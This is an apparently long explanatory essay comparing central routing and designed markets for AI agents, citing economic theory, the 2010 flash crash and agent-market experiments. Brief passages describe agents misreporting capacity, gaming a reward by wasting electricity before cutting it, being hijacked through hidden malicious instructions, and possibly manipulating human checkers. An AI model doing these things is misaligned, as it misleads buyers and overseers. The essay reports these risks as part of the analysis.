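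AI lowers the costs of search and bargaining mainly between firms, because less searching and bargaining happens inside them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents will be able to learn prices, negotiate and write contracts at very low cost, so firms will change what they make themselves and what they buy.

*Going Headless? (2026)* applies this to companies that sell AI products for fields such as accounting and law. Customers have usually bought such products as a bundle because combining parts from several suppliers was too much trouble. Suppose the bundle costs $100, while the separate parts cost $70 and combining them costs another $40. The bundle is then $10 cheaper. If an agent can combine the parts for $10, they cost $80 in total, and the customer has reason to buy them separately.

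Easier search can also create new problems. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job seekers who use AI to send so many tailored applications that employers struggle to pick out the right candidate. Something similar could happen in a market for AI services. If an agent asks 1,000 providers to quote for a $1.00 report, and each spends a tenth of a cent on its quote, the providers together spend as much as the report is worth.

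The cost of enforcement between firms is probably the hardest to reduce. An agent can check a delivery cheaply, but someone still has to answer for a report that is found to be wrong months later. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) points out that the firm that performs a task may not be the firm that must defend the result. An accountant who buys an analysis from an outside agent still has to sign the accounts, and needs evidence of how the agent reached its figures. *The Headless Firm* (2026) predicts that governance requirements and the cost of moving records between systems will keep many activities together even after agents make trading cheaper.

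Inside firms, AI mainly lowers the costs of communication and supervision. People can pass on only part of what they know, and most would rather not work, so large human organisations need layers of managers. Hadfield and Koh argue that these limits may not apply to AI agents. They cite a model by Chen, Elliott and Koh in which the economy switches abruptly from many specialised firms to a few large ones as AI makes it cheaper to keep many capabilities in one firm and different markets come to value similar capabilities.

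AI therefore lowers both of the costs Coase compared, and theory alone doesn't settle which will fall faster. A company could also set up a market among its own agents, but that has costs too. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026) applies Coase's argument to the modules of a single AI system. Competition among modules uses computing power to evaluate their performance and update the allocation, so if the system is divided too finely, competition uses more computing power than the information it produces is worth.

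### Closed systems and stale records

The argument from inspection assumes that the planner has access to the providers. A company can log everything its own agents do, but an independent operator has good reason to deny a router this access, because its tools, data and instructions are what it sells and the router's owner may run rival services. Shahidi and colleagues expect a similar conflict between online platforms and the agents that customers bring to them. A platform may restrict outside agents or require customers to use the platform's own.

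A router can still send tasks to a closed provider and grade the answers to measure its success rate. But it can't detect whether the operator has idle processors tonight or plans to move to a cheaper model next week. For that it relies on the operator's own reports, and the operator may report whatever wins more work. This is a serious objection to central direction when many companies own the agents. It largely disappears when one company owns them all, though an agent might still misreport for reasons its owner didn't intend.

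Records go out of date no matter who owns the providers. Testing a writer a thousand times cost $50 in the earlier example. At that price, testing 10,000 providers on 100 kinds of task would cost $50 million a round, nearly as much as all the x402 payments that Hodge counted over sixteen months. A sensibly designed router would test far less and rely mostly on results from ordinary work, but it would then have little data on the providers it seldom used and none on new ones. A sole owner at least knows when it has changed a model, whereas an independent operator can replace the model behind its service overnight, and whoever runs the router may notice only when tasks start to fail.

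A market has this expense too, because buyers also need to know which sellers are reliable. A central record can be cheaper than separate ones. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count n links when everyone reports to a hub and n(n − 1) when everyone deals with everyone else, or 100 against 9,900 for 100 parties. They accept, though, that some decisions must stay local even in an economy run entirely by AI. A trading program or a drone may have only milliseconds to respond, and a message to headquarters could take too long.

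### Can a computer work out the plan?

Even a planner with perfect records has to turn them into a plan. Shalizi examined this for linear programming, a method that Leonid Kantorovich helped to invent and hoped to use for Soviet planning. It finds the most valuable plan when both the value of output and the limits on production follow simple proportions. With n quantities to choose and m constraints, the best guarantee Shalizi cites is a number of steps proportional to

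(m + n)^(3/2) × n² × log(1/ε),

where ε is the error that the planners will accept. If the constraints increase in line with the quantities, the number of steps rises roughly as n^3.5, and a problem 1,000 times larger takes about 30 billion times as long.

The Soviet economy had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi assumed that a computer could solve a problem of that size in one second, which allowed for about a decade of progress in hardware. But a coat in Smolensk is of no use to somebody in Moscow, so a plan has to treat the same product in different places as different products. With 1,000 locations there are 12 billion quantities to choose, and computing one plan would take about 1,000 years. Lange's prices don't help, because computing the best prices is, as far as anyone knows, as hard as computing the best plan.

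A router may have a much easier problem. Suppose it has a million tasks and 10,000 providers, all with spare capacity. There are 10 billion possible pairings, close to the size of Shalizi's thousand-year problem, but the router can assign each task separately. It needs about 10 billion simple comparisons, which an ordinary computer can make in seconds.

Scarcity makes this harder by tying the tasks together. If writer A has time for only half the reports, giving it one more means moving another to a different writer. Chains of services add combinations, since 20 searchers, 20 writers and 20 checkers can form 8,000 teams for each report. Fixed costs add another difficulty, because if a provider has to build an index before its first search, halving the number of searches doesn't halve the cost. No general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. These difficulties arise whether one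 company owns the agents or many do.

Shalizi thinks planning works in limited domains if the planners have good data, and that more computing power will extend those domains. A firm also has an advantage over a national planner because it can aim at profit, while the planner first has to decide how many towels are worth one coat. A company that directs its own agents meets these conditions fairly well. A router for the whole economy would have to weigh the aims of users who disagree, and if it did this by asking what they would pay, it would be using prices again.

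Markets can demand too much calculation as well. In *Duality between Knowledge Centralization and Market Completeness?*, a short note he calls "seriously underbaked", Shalizi observes that the standard theory guarantees equilibrium only if there is a market for every good in every possible circumstance. A buyer of searches would need one price for tomorrow if the data centre is working, another if it has failed, and more for every other event that might matter. Markets could therefore replace the planner's impossible calculation with unbearable transaction costs for a huge number of traders. Shalizi suspects an exact trade-off between centralising knowledge and completing the set of markets, but he doesn't prove it. A company that owns all the agents can avoid most of these trading costs, so the point counts in favour of central direction in that case.

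### Knowledge that does not exist yet

In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering facts that nobody would otherwise know. Better records and faster computers don't give a planner these facts, because it can test only the providers that exist. Suppose a builder believes that a small model with a good archive of court records could write legal reports at a tenth of the usual price. The planner can't check this from any log, because nobody has tried it.

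For a company that owns every agent, the most serious objection to central direction is that a few people decide which new ideas get tried. A builder in an open market can risk some money to find out whether an idea works, but a builder inside the company has to persuade whoever controls the budget. A planner guided by past results has little reason to fund something untested. The company can hold internal contests and set money aside for experiments, but the same few people will still choose which ideas to try.

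It matters less for a router that serves many independent providers. Builders can still try things that the router's owner would never have funded, and the router can test newcomers with a few trial tasks. Whether anyone builds the legal service then depends on how many trial tasks the router gives to unknown providers, and on whether a builder who succeeds can expect enough work to cover the cost of trying.

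## The case for markets under rules designed in advance

A rule about how many trial tasks a newcomer gets affects who can compete. Every market for AI services has rules like this, including some that nobody chose, such as which currency agents pay in or whether a bad provider can return under a new name. People who hold the third position agree that markets can coordinate AI providers, but they think an undesigned market may do so in ways that are bad for people. They think somebody should settle the main rules before the trade grows large.

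Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue for this position at length in *Virtual Agent Economies*. They work at Google DeepMind but write in a personal capacity.

### The current path

Tomašev and colleagues classify agent economies by origin and permeability. An intentional economy is one that somebody built for a purpose, while a spontaneous one arose because many people adopted agents. Permeability is how easily events inside the agent economy affect the human economy, and vice versa. A laboratory market in which agents trade play money is intentional and almost impermeable. If agents pay ordinary companies in dollars and nobody planned the whole arrangement, the economy is spontaneous and fully permeable, and the agents have in effect joined the human economy.

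Unless something changes, Tomašev and colleagues expect a vast agent economy to emerge by accident, and they think it will probably be permeable, meaning open to the human economy. The payment systems launched so far are consistent with this. Companies designed the individual protocols without anyone planning the overall system, and most of the money is dollars or tokens pegged to the dollar. The agent economy is not yet vast, since little money moves between agents.

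One company can't change this path alone, because permeability depends on what everybody does. A provider that accepts only a separate currency will lose customers to providers that take dollars, even if everyone would be safer with the separate currency.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

A trade can benefit both parties and still do harm, because neither has to pay for the costs the trade imposes on others. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on market design, gives the example of a database that many agents search. If one agent fills it with near-copies of existing entries, everyone else's searches become less accurate and more expensive. Suppose removing the copies first would cost the agent $0.10, and leaving them in would cost 500 other users a tenth of a cent each, or $0.50 in total. The agent saves $0.10 by leaving them in, but total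 welfare is $0.40 lower than if it had removed them.

The proposed remedy is a Pigouvian tax, which charges people for the harm they do to others. The database would compare each new entry with its verified ones and charge more for a closer match, so an entry that was 95% redundant would incur a high fee and a new, verifiable one a low fee. If the fee for the copies were $0.50, the agent in the example would remove them. But similarity is only a rough guide to harm, and some duplication is useful. Tomašev and colleagues accept that each kind of problem would need its own way of estimating what information is worth, and they don't supply one.

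They also suggest a very small tax on each interaction between agents. They don't propose a rate, and they warn that such taxes have risks. If the tax were a tenth of a cent per request, asking 1,000 providers to quote for a $1.00 report would cost as much as the report, so an agent would ask only a few and might miss an unknown provider with the best offer.

Competition on price can also put careful agents at a disadvantage. Suppose one writing agent spends $0.07 on a report because it screens its sources for hidden malicious instructions, while another skips this and spends $0.05. Buyers who look only at price will choose the cheaper agent, even though screening also benefits other people, such as those whose data a hijacked agent might leak. Tomašev and colleagues propose letting careful agents earn safety certificates and charge more, though they concede that the risks of a complex task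 are often hard to estimate in advance.

### Unequal buying power

An auction gives a scarce service to the highest bidder, and what a person can bid depends on wealth as well as need. Suppose one user's agent bids $5 for an hour of computing to plan a party, while another user needs the hour to research a medical treatment but can afford only $2. The first user gets the hour, and this counts as the outcome with the higher welfare if value means what people will pay. Richer users can also buy more capable agents. Early studies suggest that such agents negotiate better deals, and their users can spend the gains on still better agents.

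Tomašev and colleagues respond with an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Each user would receive the same amount of a special agent currency, and the users' agents would bid with it for shared resources such as computing power, data and priority in a queue.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben have 100 credits each, and there are ten hours of computing and ten database queries to share. Ana mostly wants hours and Ben mostly wants queries. If hours and queries cost ten credits each, Ana buys eight hours and two queries, and Ben buys two hours and eight queries. Everything sells, and both spend their whole budget.

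This division passes Dworkin's envy test because neither Ana nor Ben prefers the other's bundle. They had equal budgets and faced the same prices, so each could have bought what the other bought but chose something else.

Credits also let agents trade favours. If two agents want the same hotel for the same dates, one can give way in return for credits and spend them on something that matters more to its user.

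The envy test is harder to pass when goods can't be divided. If only one hour is for sale and nothing else is worth buying, one user will get it for 100 credits, and the other will envy the winner and be left with 100 useless credits. Tomašev and colleagues do not say which type of auction to use, how often to renew the credits, or how freely users could exchange credits for dollars. The last question matters a great deal, because rich users would regain their advantage if they could buy extra credits.

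They acknowledge that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other protection. They also note that a fair division may produce less total value than the best unfair one.

### Agents that react alike, and losses that spread

Agents built on the same model may react to news in the same way at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 buyers use such agents and their search provider fails. If every agent decides within a second that the same rival is the best replacement, the rival's price will jump or its servers will fail, and the agents will all switch to the next one. Buyers whose agents use different models would probably spread out over several rivals.

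Speed makes this more dangerous because people can't intervene in time. Tomašev and colleagues cite the "flash crash" in the American markets on 6 May 2010. The staffs of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010).

Prices were already falling that day on bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 pm a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth more than $4 billion. Mother Jones (2010) quotes the official finding that the program was set to target sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

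High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon volume was high even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, were buying contracts and quickly reselling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. If reselling doubles a minute's volume from 20,000 contracts to 40,000, a program set to sell 9% of that volume doubles its sales from 1,800 to 3,600.

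The E-Mini lost more than 5% in the four and a half minutes before 2:45. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), describes how arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, then moved to other venues and spread the disruption within minutes. According to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010), the Dow Jones index was down 3.91% at 2:40 and 9.16% a few minutes later.

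The CFTC and SEC counted more than 20,000 trades during the flash crash, in more than 300 securities, at prices that differed by over 60% from the securities' values shortly before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. But such prices were rare. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about $56 billion of shares changed hands in twenty minutes, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price.

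CME Group's futures exchange already had a rule for sudden falls. At 2:45:28 its system stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover, even though the fund's program continued selling until 2:51. This is fairly good evidence that a simple rule, set in advance, can stop a fast fall without anyone finding the cause first. But the pause covered only the futures. Buyers of individual shares were disappearing at about the same time, and most of the absurd prices occurred in those shares.

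The cause is still disputed. CME Group (2010) replied that the fund's order made up only 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million E-Mini contracts and less than 9% of volume while it was being filled, and Chilton found no single culprit. The crash does show how trading programs can make a fall in prices much faster. It is weaker evidence about agents that share a model, because the programs belonged to different firms.

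In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues propose similar circuit breakers for agent markets. A sudden rise in the number of transactions might first trigger higher fees or a speed limit for the agents responsible. A larger disturbance could halt all nonessential trade until an investigation identified the problem. They don't give thresholds, which would be difficult to set low enough to halt trade before most of the damage is done, but high enough to avoid halting it whenever business is brisk.

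### Separating the agent economy

A separate currency could also help to contain a crash. Under this proposal, agents would trade in credits, and users could exchange credits for dollars only at controlled points, with some human oversight. A collapse in the price of credits need not then spread to dollar markets. The separation could also limit a user's losses. If she buys 1,000 credits for $10 and a malicious website tricks her agent into spending them all, she loses only the $10, because the agent can't reach her bank account.

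A separate currency limits financial losses but not service failures. If an agent runs a florist's website in return for credits and then breaks down, the florist loses real customers.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed economy would be useless, because the agents' work has value only if it reaches people. But any channel that lets useful work out can also let harm out, which they call the leakage problem. They suggest that people verify outputs such as payments and computer code before these affect the outside world.

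Having a person check each small trade would cost more than the trade is worth. At $30 an hour, one minute of checking costs $0.50, more than three times the average x402 payment of 14 cents. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a very capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking it.

They therefore favour partial separation, which would be stricter for higher risks. Agents might have to pass tests in a closed economy before working in a high-risk sector, but not a low-risk one. This reduces the loss of useful trade, but somebody still has to decide which trades are risky, and small purchases that look harmless may be dangerous in combination.

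### Markets with a mission

The rules described so far are meant to limit harm. Tomašev and colleagues also want to direct agents towards public goals through "mission economies", an idea they take from the economist Mariana Mazzucato. A public body sets a goal, such as cutting pollution, and shapes the market so that work towards the goal pays. With AI agents, software could check each contribution and pay for it, perhaps in a currency created for the mission.

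One trial that Tomašev and colleagues suggest would use the energy grid of a university campus. Each building might have an agent that earns credits by using less electricity at busy times. But if the credits depend on the drop from last week's use, an agent can waste electricity for a week and then earn credits for stopping. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that agents may collect rewards without doing the work the rewards were meant to encourage. They call for careful design of objectives but offer no general way to prevent this problem.

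They also report five criticisms of government-run mission policies: governments treat the goal as beyond question, rely too much on direction from the top, listen to too few kinds of people, favour chosen companies, and cause unintended side effects. They reply that missions should reward results rather than particular solutions, and that society should choose the goals by democratic consensus. This reply doesn't cover goals on which people continue to disagree.

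### Identity and accountability

These rules all work only if somebody can tell which agent did what and who is responsible for it. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving each agent a permanent identifier with a cryptographic key, so that it can sign its transactions. An agent could also collect signed credentials. For example, a marketplace might certify that a seller has completed 500 jobs. A new buyer could verify the signature and then decide whether to trust the marketplace.

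Equal budgets also require a defence against Sybil attacks, in which one person could invent 1,000 users to collect 1,000 budgets. The proposed defence is proof of personhood, a credential showing that a real and unique person is behind an account. Some systems issue it after an iris scan, and others rely on verified people to vouch for newcomers.

Tamper-proof records would then allow three levels of oversight. Automated overseers would watch the market and flag suspicious activity, a second automated system could freeze an account or a payment while it gathered evidence, and human experts would decide the hardest cases. If several agents caused harm together, the law could treat the group as a single entity, much as it treats a company. Unlike a company, though, a temporary group of agents with several owners may have no assets of its own, and Tomašev and colleagues don't explain how to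 divide the liability.

Their two papers also differ on who should keep the register. *Virtual Agent Economies* recommends identifiers that need no central authority. *Distributional AGI Safety* prefers a central directory, which would link every agent, including agents that other agents create, to a verified legal owner. Victims could find the responsible owner more easily with a central directory, but whoever ran it could exclude a provider from the market.

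### An experiment with the rules

*When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026) tests whether rules change outcomes in Diagon, a market built for 25 AI agents from five model families, including GPT, Gemini and Claude. Each agent starts with $1 and one of five sets of skills, such as coding or data science. In every round, it receives two tasks and must put both up for auction.

The other agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a plan. The buyer chooses a bid, inspects the finished work and pays between 50% and 100% of the bid price. Each payment goes on both parties' records. Liu and colleagues call any payment below 95% a dispute. Every six rounds, a copy of the richest agent replaces the poorest and starts with an empty record.

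Over three runs of 24 rounds, the agents made 1,957 trades and ended with an average of $166.0. When each agent did its own tasks instead, the average was $50.5.

This gap exaggerates the benefit of trade, because the payment rules also differed. A buyer in the market collects the full outside reward for a task even when the work is wrong, while an agent working alone collects only in proportion to its score. That score averaged 0.46, so the market would bring in roughly twice as much reward for work of the same quality. The share of tasks done correctly is a fairer measure, and it showed a much smaller improvement, from 49.7% without trade to 59.3% with it.

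Liu and colleagues then changed one rule at a time. Showing agents which model family they were dealing with had the largest effect, reducing trade between different families from 86% of the total to 67%. Random matching among five families of five agents would give about 83%, so agents hardly favoured their own family until they could identify it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that anonymity helps prevent segregation. The finding may not carry over to real markets, because in Diagon the family model only makes the trading decisions, and all agents hire from the same three worker models to do the tasks. A buyer therefore learns little about the likely quality of the work from the family name, whereas in a real market the model behind a service may matter a great deal.

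Changing the agents' instructions also had unexpected results. Telling agents to be honest led to more disputes than telling them to be adversarial, and contractors received less. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, but an honest buyer should pay less for poor work. Adversarial instructions mainly made agents trade less with other families, and instructions to collaborate lowered the quality of the work.

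Harsher selection, which removed three agents every three rounds, worsened every outcome tested. Cutting the tasks to a tenth of their normal size made the market collapse, because the gains no longer covered the cost of deciding what to bid and whom to hire.

Liu and colleagues ran each altered market only once. The three standard runs ended with average wealth between $153.6 and $177.0, so small differences could be chance. The fall in trade between families is probably too large to be chance. The experiment supports the general claim that rules matter, but it doesn't test a separate currency, a mission or a tax on harm. Wealth became unequal even though the agents started with equal money, but they could keep what they earned, and nobody renewed their budgets.

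### What designers know, and whom their rules favour

Hayek's argument about scattered knowledge also applies to the people who write the rules. To set a fee for redundant data, they need to know how much harm it does. To set a circuit breaker, they need to know what normal trade looks like in a market that barely exists. The Diagon results, in which honesty increased disputes, suggest that sensible guesses can be wrong.

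A designer needs less knowledge than a planner. The designer of the database fee has to estimate the average harm from a redundant entry, while a planner would have to decide what every agent should write. To learn the rest of what a designer needs to know, Tomašev and colleagues rely on small supervised trials, such as one involving a city's delivery vehicles or a farming district's water supply, and would expand only what works. Liu and colleagues also want experiments soon, because rules become hard to change once agents and businesses have adapted to them.

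Trials are useful for finding out whether agents exploit a reward or a fee, but less useful for learning about crashes. The flash crash depended on very fast trading and on links between markets, and a contained trial has few such links by design. Acting early is also risky, because a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a good one.

Rules can also protect established companies. Suppose a safety certificate costs $10,000. A provider that sells a million reports pays one cent per report, but a newcomer that sells 10,000 pays $1 per report, which is the whole price in the earlier example. Large companies are also likely to have more influence over the rules, since they can afford to send experts to every meeting.

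Tomašev and colleagues want open standards so that agents from any company can find customers and trade on any platform. *Distributional AGI Safety* also proposes taxing excessive accumulation of computing power and balancing central and decentralised oversight. Open standards would help a newcomer reach buyers, but the newcomer would still have to pay for the certificate. A regulator could instead charge every provider one cent per report sold, but it would then have to cover the cost of testing providers that don't sell enough.

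## Do AI providers know their own costs and chances of success?

An auction among AI providers, whether or not its rules are designed in advance, is useful only if the bids contain information the buyer doesn't already have. If a writing agent's bid reflects only its average success rate, a router can find the same figure in its records, and the auction is unnecessary. Bidding helps when the agent can tell that a particular report suits it better or worse than most, or when its operator knows that the work will cost less than usual that night.

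### What a bid has to add

*MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) models a buyer who has one task and a choice of two providers. The paper gives only formulas, so suppose a completed task is worth $1.00. A small provider costs $0.05 and succeeds 60% of the time, and a large one costs $0.30 and succeeds 90% of the time. Their successes are independent, so whether one fails doesn't change the other's chance of failing.

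Always hiring the small provider produces 0.60 × $1.00 − $0.05 = $0.55 of welfare, and always hiring the large one produces $0.60. If the buyer hires both at once and uses whichever result is correct, the chance of success rises to 96% and the cost to $0.35, which leaves $0.61 of welfare.

Now suppose each provider knows in advance whether it can do each task, and the buyer pays only for success. A provider that will succeed can ask for as little as its cost, and one that will fail won't bid. The small provider wins the 60% of tasks it can do, for a gain of $0.95 each. The large one wins the 36% that only it can do, for a gain of $0.70 each. Nobody bids on the other 4%, so nobody wastes money on them. Welfare averages 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.36 × 0.70 = $0.822 per task.

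Fradkin and Krishnan prove that if a completed task is worth more than either provider's cost, this market never does worse than hiring one provider every time or both at once. Perfect self-knowledge is a strong assumption. They accept that a weaker signal would also help if it adds to what the buyer already knows.

The paper doesn't calculate what happens when providers know only their average costs and success rates, but the arithmetic is short. To break even, the small provider must ask for $0.05 / 0.60 = $0.083 per success, and the large one for $0.30 / 0.90 = $0.333. The small provider always wins on price, and welfare is $0.55. The buyer would do better hiring the large provider every time, without an auction.

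The proof also leaves out the option of trying the providers in turn. If the buyer can detect a failure for free, and hires the large provider only after the small one has failed, the chance of success is again 96% and the average cost is $0.05 + 0.40 × $0.30 = $0.17. Welfare is then $0.79, only about three cents below the perfect market, even if the providers have no self-knowledge. Trying in turn takes longer, and detecting a failure is rarely free, but the buyer could spend up to $0.19 checking the small provider's work and still do at least as well as with the large provider alone.

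A similar calculation shows how accurate self-knowledge has to be. Suppose the buyer hires the small provider when that provider predicts it will succeed, and the large one otherwise. If the small provider's predictions are right 80% of the time, both when it would succeed and when it would fail, welfare is about $0.72. The predictions need to be right about 55% of the time to beat always hiring the large provider, but about 96% of the time to beat trying the small one first when checking its work is free. So modest self-knowledge is valuable when failures are hard to detect but adds very little when they are easy to detect.

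### How well six models predicted their own work

Fradkin and Krishnan asked six models to forecast their own performance on 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of real problems in open-source Python projects with tests that show whether a fix works. After reading each task, each model estimated its chance of solving it in one attempt and how many tokens it would use. Fradkin and Krishnan compared these forecasts with runs in which the models could use a command line, run tests and revise their work.

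They then turned each forecast into a bid in a simulated auction. One model at a time bid against a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1. If the bid was below the maximum, the model won the task and earned the maximum price for a success, but a failure carried a $2 penalty. This rewards honest bids for the same reason as a second-price auction. With a stated success probability of p, the break-even bid is

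(token cost + $2 × (1 − p)) / p.

| Model | Stated success | Actual success | Tokens forecast | Tokens used | Auctions won | Profit per task | Profit with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% | $0.080 | $0.260 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 | 29.3% | $0.064 | $0.288 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% | $0.303 | $0.391 |
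| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 | 21.6% | $0.050 | $0.375 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% | $0.006 | $0.385 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 | 5.3% | $0.007 | $0.227 |

The models' actual success rates lie within about five percentage points of one another, while their stated rates span more than 30 points, so a buyer who hired the most confident model would mostly be selecting for overconfidence.

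A useful bid has to distinguish one task from another, so an accurate average isn't enough. Fradkin and Krishnan scored the models' forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for success, 0 for failure). They compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the model's average success rate. Only the two Claude models beat this baseline, by 6% and 2%. GPT-5.2's error was 19.5% larger than the baseline's. Raising all of its forecasts by 17 percentage points, to correct their average, would only bring its error almost exactly level with the baseline's.

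Every model also underestimated its token use. The size of the typical shortfall is unclear, because the main text of *MarketBench* gives the median forecast as 2% of actual use and the appendix gives 19%.

These errors led to lost work in the auction. The risk of the penalty adds about $0.15 to a bid at Gemini's average stated success rate, but $1.16 at GPT-5.2's, which is more than the highest possible price. Gemini therefore won most of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won hardly any, although the two solved the same share of tasks.

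Every model earned less than it would have if it had known exactly which tasks it could solve. Gemini's published profit looks too high, though. At its win rate, penalties for the 19% of tasks it failed would cost about $0.33 per task, and payments for the rest could bring in only about $0.40. The published profit seems to leave out part of the penalty, so the win rates are more reliable evidence than the profits.

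Fradkin and Krishnan next showed each model a card summarising its record on the other tasks. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5's card showed that it had solved 81.5% of the others while predicting 76.6%, and that it typically used 2.4 times as many tokens as it forecast. With the cards, the six models' average stated success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, close to the actual 79.0%. Their Brier scores improved but remained slightly worse than if they had always predicted the average success rate. Average auction profit fell from $0.085 to $0.082 per task. The cards contained no private information, since a router with the same records could make the same correction.

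### A market for fifty tasks

In a further trial, the six models competed for 50 of the tasks. Each stated an asking price and a probability of success, p, and a program scored the bids as

p × (value − ask) − (1 − p) × penalty − expected cost.

The model with the highest score got the task, and if it failed, a different model made a second attempt. Fradkin and Krishnan paid the running costs themselves, so they call the system market-like rather than a market.

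The market solved 29 tasks. GPT-5.2 working alone under the same conditions, also with two attempts, solved 24. Fradkin and Krishnan then replaced the scoring rule with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that read the tasks and assigned the workers. The router solved 27, and a rerun of the market for comparison solved 23. When the models saw their own records before bidding and were told to start from their past success rate, the market solved 28.

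The totals of 29 and 23 come from the same market working on the same tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan warn that a single trial of 50 tasks is imprecise, with chance variation about as large as the differences they wanted to measure. If each task were a coin toss, the standard deviation of the total would be about 3.5 tasks. The results therefore don't show whether the market or the router is better. Fradkin and Krishnan tentatively attribute the advantage over GPT-5.2 alone to the variety of models, and the poor rerun mainly to Gemini, whose confident bids won it too many tasks.

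Better tools made a bigger difference than either method of allocation. In this trial, a model could submit only one patch per attempt, without running tests. With a command line and test results, GPT-5.2 alone solved 37 of the 50 tasks. Choosing the best model for each task with hindsight would have raised that only to 42.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Successors to the models in MarketBench may predict their own performance more accurately, and some evidence suggests a trend in that direction. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a calibration test for language models, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6.

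Models are still poor at forecasting how long a whole job will take them. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked three recent models how long they would take on each of 222 tasks, then timed them. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three, while the median job took 13 minutes for Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.6 for Fable, 2.9 for Astra and 3.8 for Sol, and most were too high. Sol's forecasts were about three times the actual time on both short and long tasks, so a buyer with records of its past jobs could correct much of the error by dividing its forecasts by three.

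Cheap models probably misjudge their chances of success more than expensive ones do. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had models predict their success on command-line tasks before starting. Predictions from GLM-5.2, a large model, were 13 to 15 percentage points too high on two sets of tasks. Those from two models small enough to run on a consumer device were 22 to 41 points too high. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none of its 32. If an auction relied on these predictions, Qwen would win the task whenever it bid less than GLM-5.2.

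Difficulty seems to matter as much as the model. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 harder programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which had slightly underestimated its chances in MarketBench, solved only 27% of them, but after finishing it gave its solutions an average 61% chance of being correct. Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before starting averaged 99%, and it solved 22%. When a task that a model solved was paired with one that it failed, its advance forecast was higher for the solved task between 53% and 64% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) also found that every model overestimated its chances, on 1,140 short Python tasks, though most could tell easy tasks from hard ones better than chance.

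A bidder's forecast of its own success may beat chance and still give the buyer no information specific to that bidder. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models whether they could answer questions on subjects including law and mathematics. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they predicted success. When one model predicted it could answer and another predicted it couldn't, the first was barely more likely to do better, after adjusting for differences in average ability. Claude's forecasts predicted Gemini's performance about as well as Claude's.

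If this holds for paid work, a buyer could learn almost as much by asking one model how hard a task is as by collecting bids from twenty. But the finding concerns yes-or-no answers about test questions, and it covers only the models, not their operators. The operators' private information could still make a bid useful.

Costs are also hard to predict, partly because they vary by chance. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 programming tasks. One run could use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task. The models' own forecasts were systematically too low, and their correlation with actual use was at best 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Some forecasts also cost more than they could be worth. Two older Claude models spent over twice as much on the forecast as on the task itself, while GPT-5.2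 spent less than 6% as much.

An outsider with records of past runs can predict a model's token use at least as well as the model itself can. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue et al., 2026) trained a predictor on completed runs and tested it on programming tasks done by GPT-5.4. Before work began, the predictor's estimates of total token use were off by an average of 144,000 tokens, compared with 152,000 for the model's own estimates. Once work was under way, its estimates of the remaining tokens were off by an average of 80,000, compared with 126,000 for the model's. This favours a router that can observe the work in progress, since a market could use the same predictor only if providers shared their logs.

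### Correcting bids with records

An auction can correct providers' forecasts before choosing a winner if their errors follow a pattern. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) built a system in which each model states its confidence, and a program trained on past results for similar tasks converts it into a more realistic probability. The model with the best combination of corrected probability and cost gets the task. With two models to choose from, the auction scored 71.9% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 68.1% for the stronger model alone. The gain was smaller on scientific programming, at 44.4% compared with 44.2%, probably because the correction had been trained on competition problems instead. So the correction seems to need records from the same kind of work, which a new provider or a new kind of task won't have.

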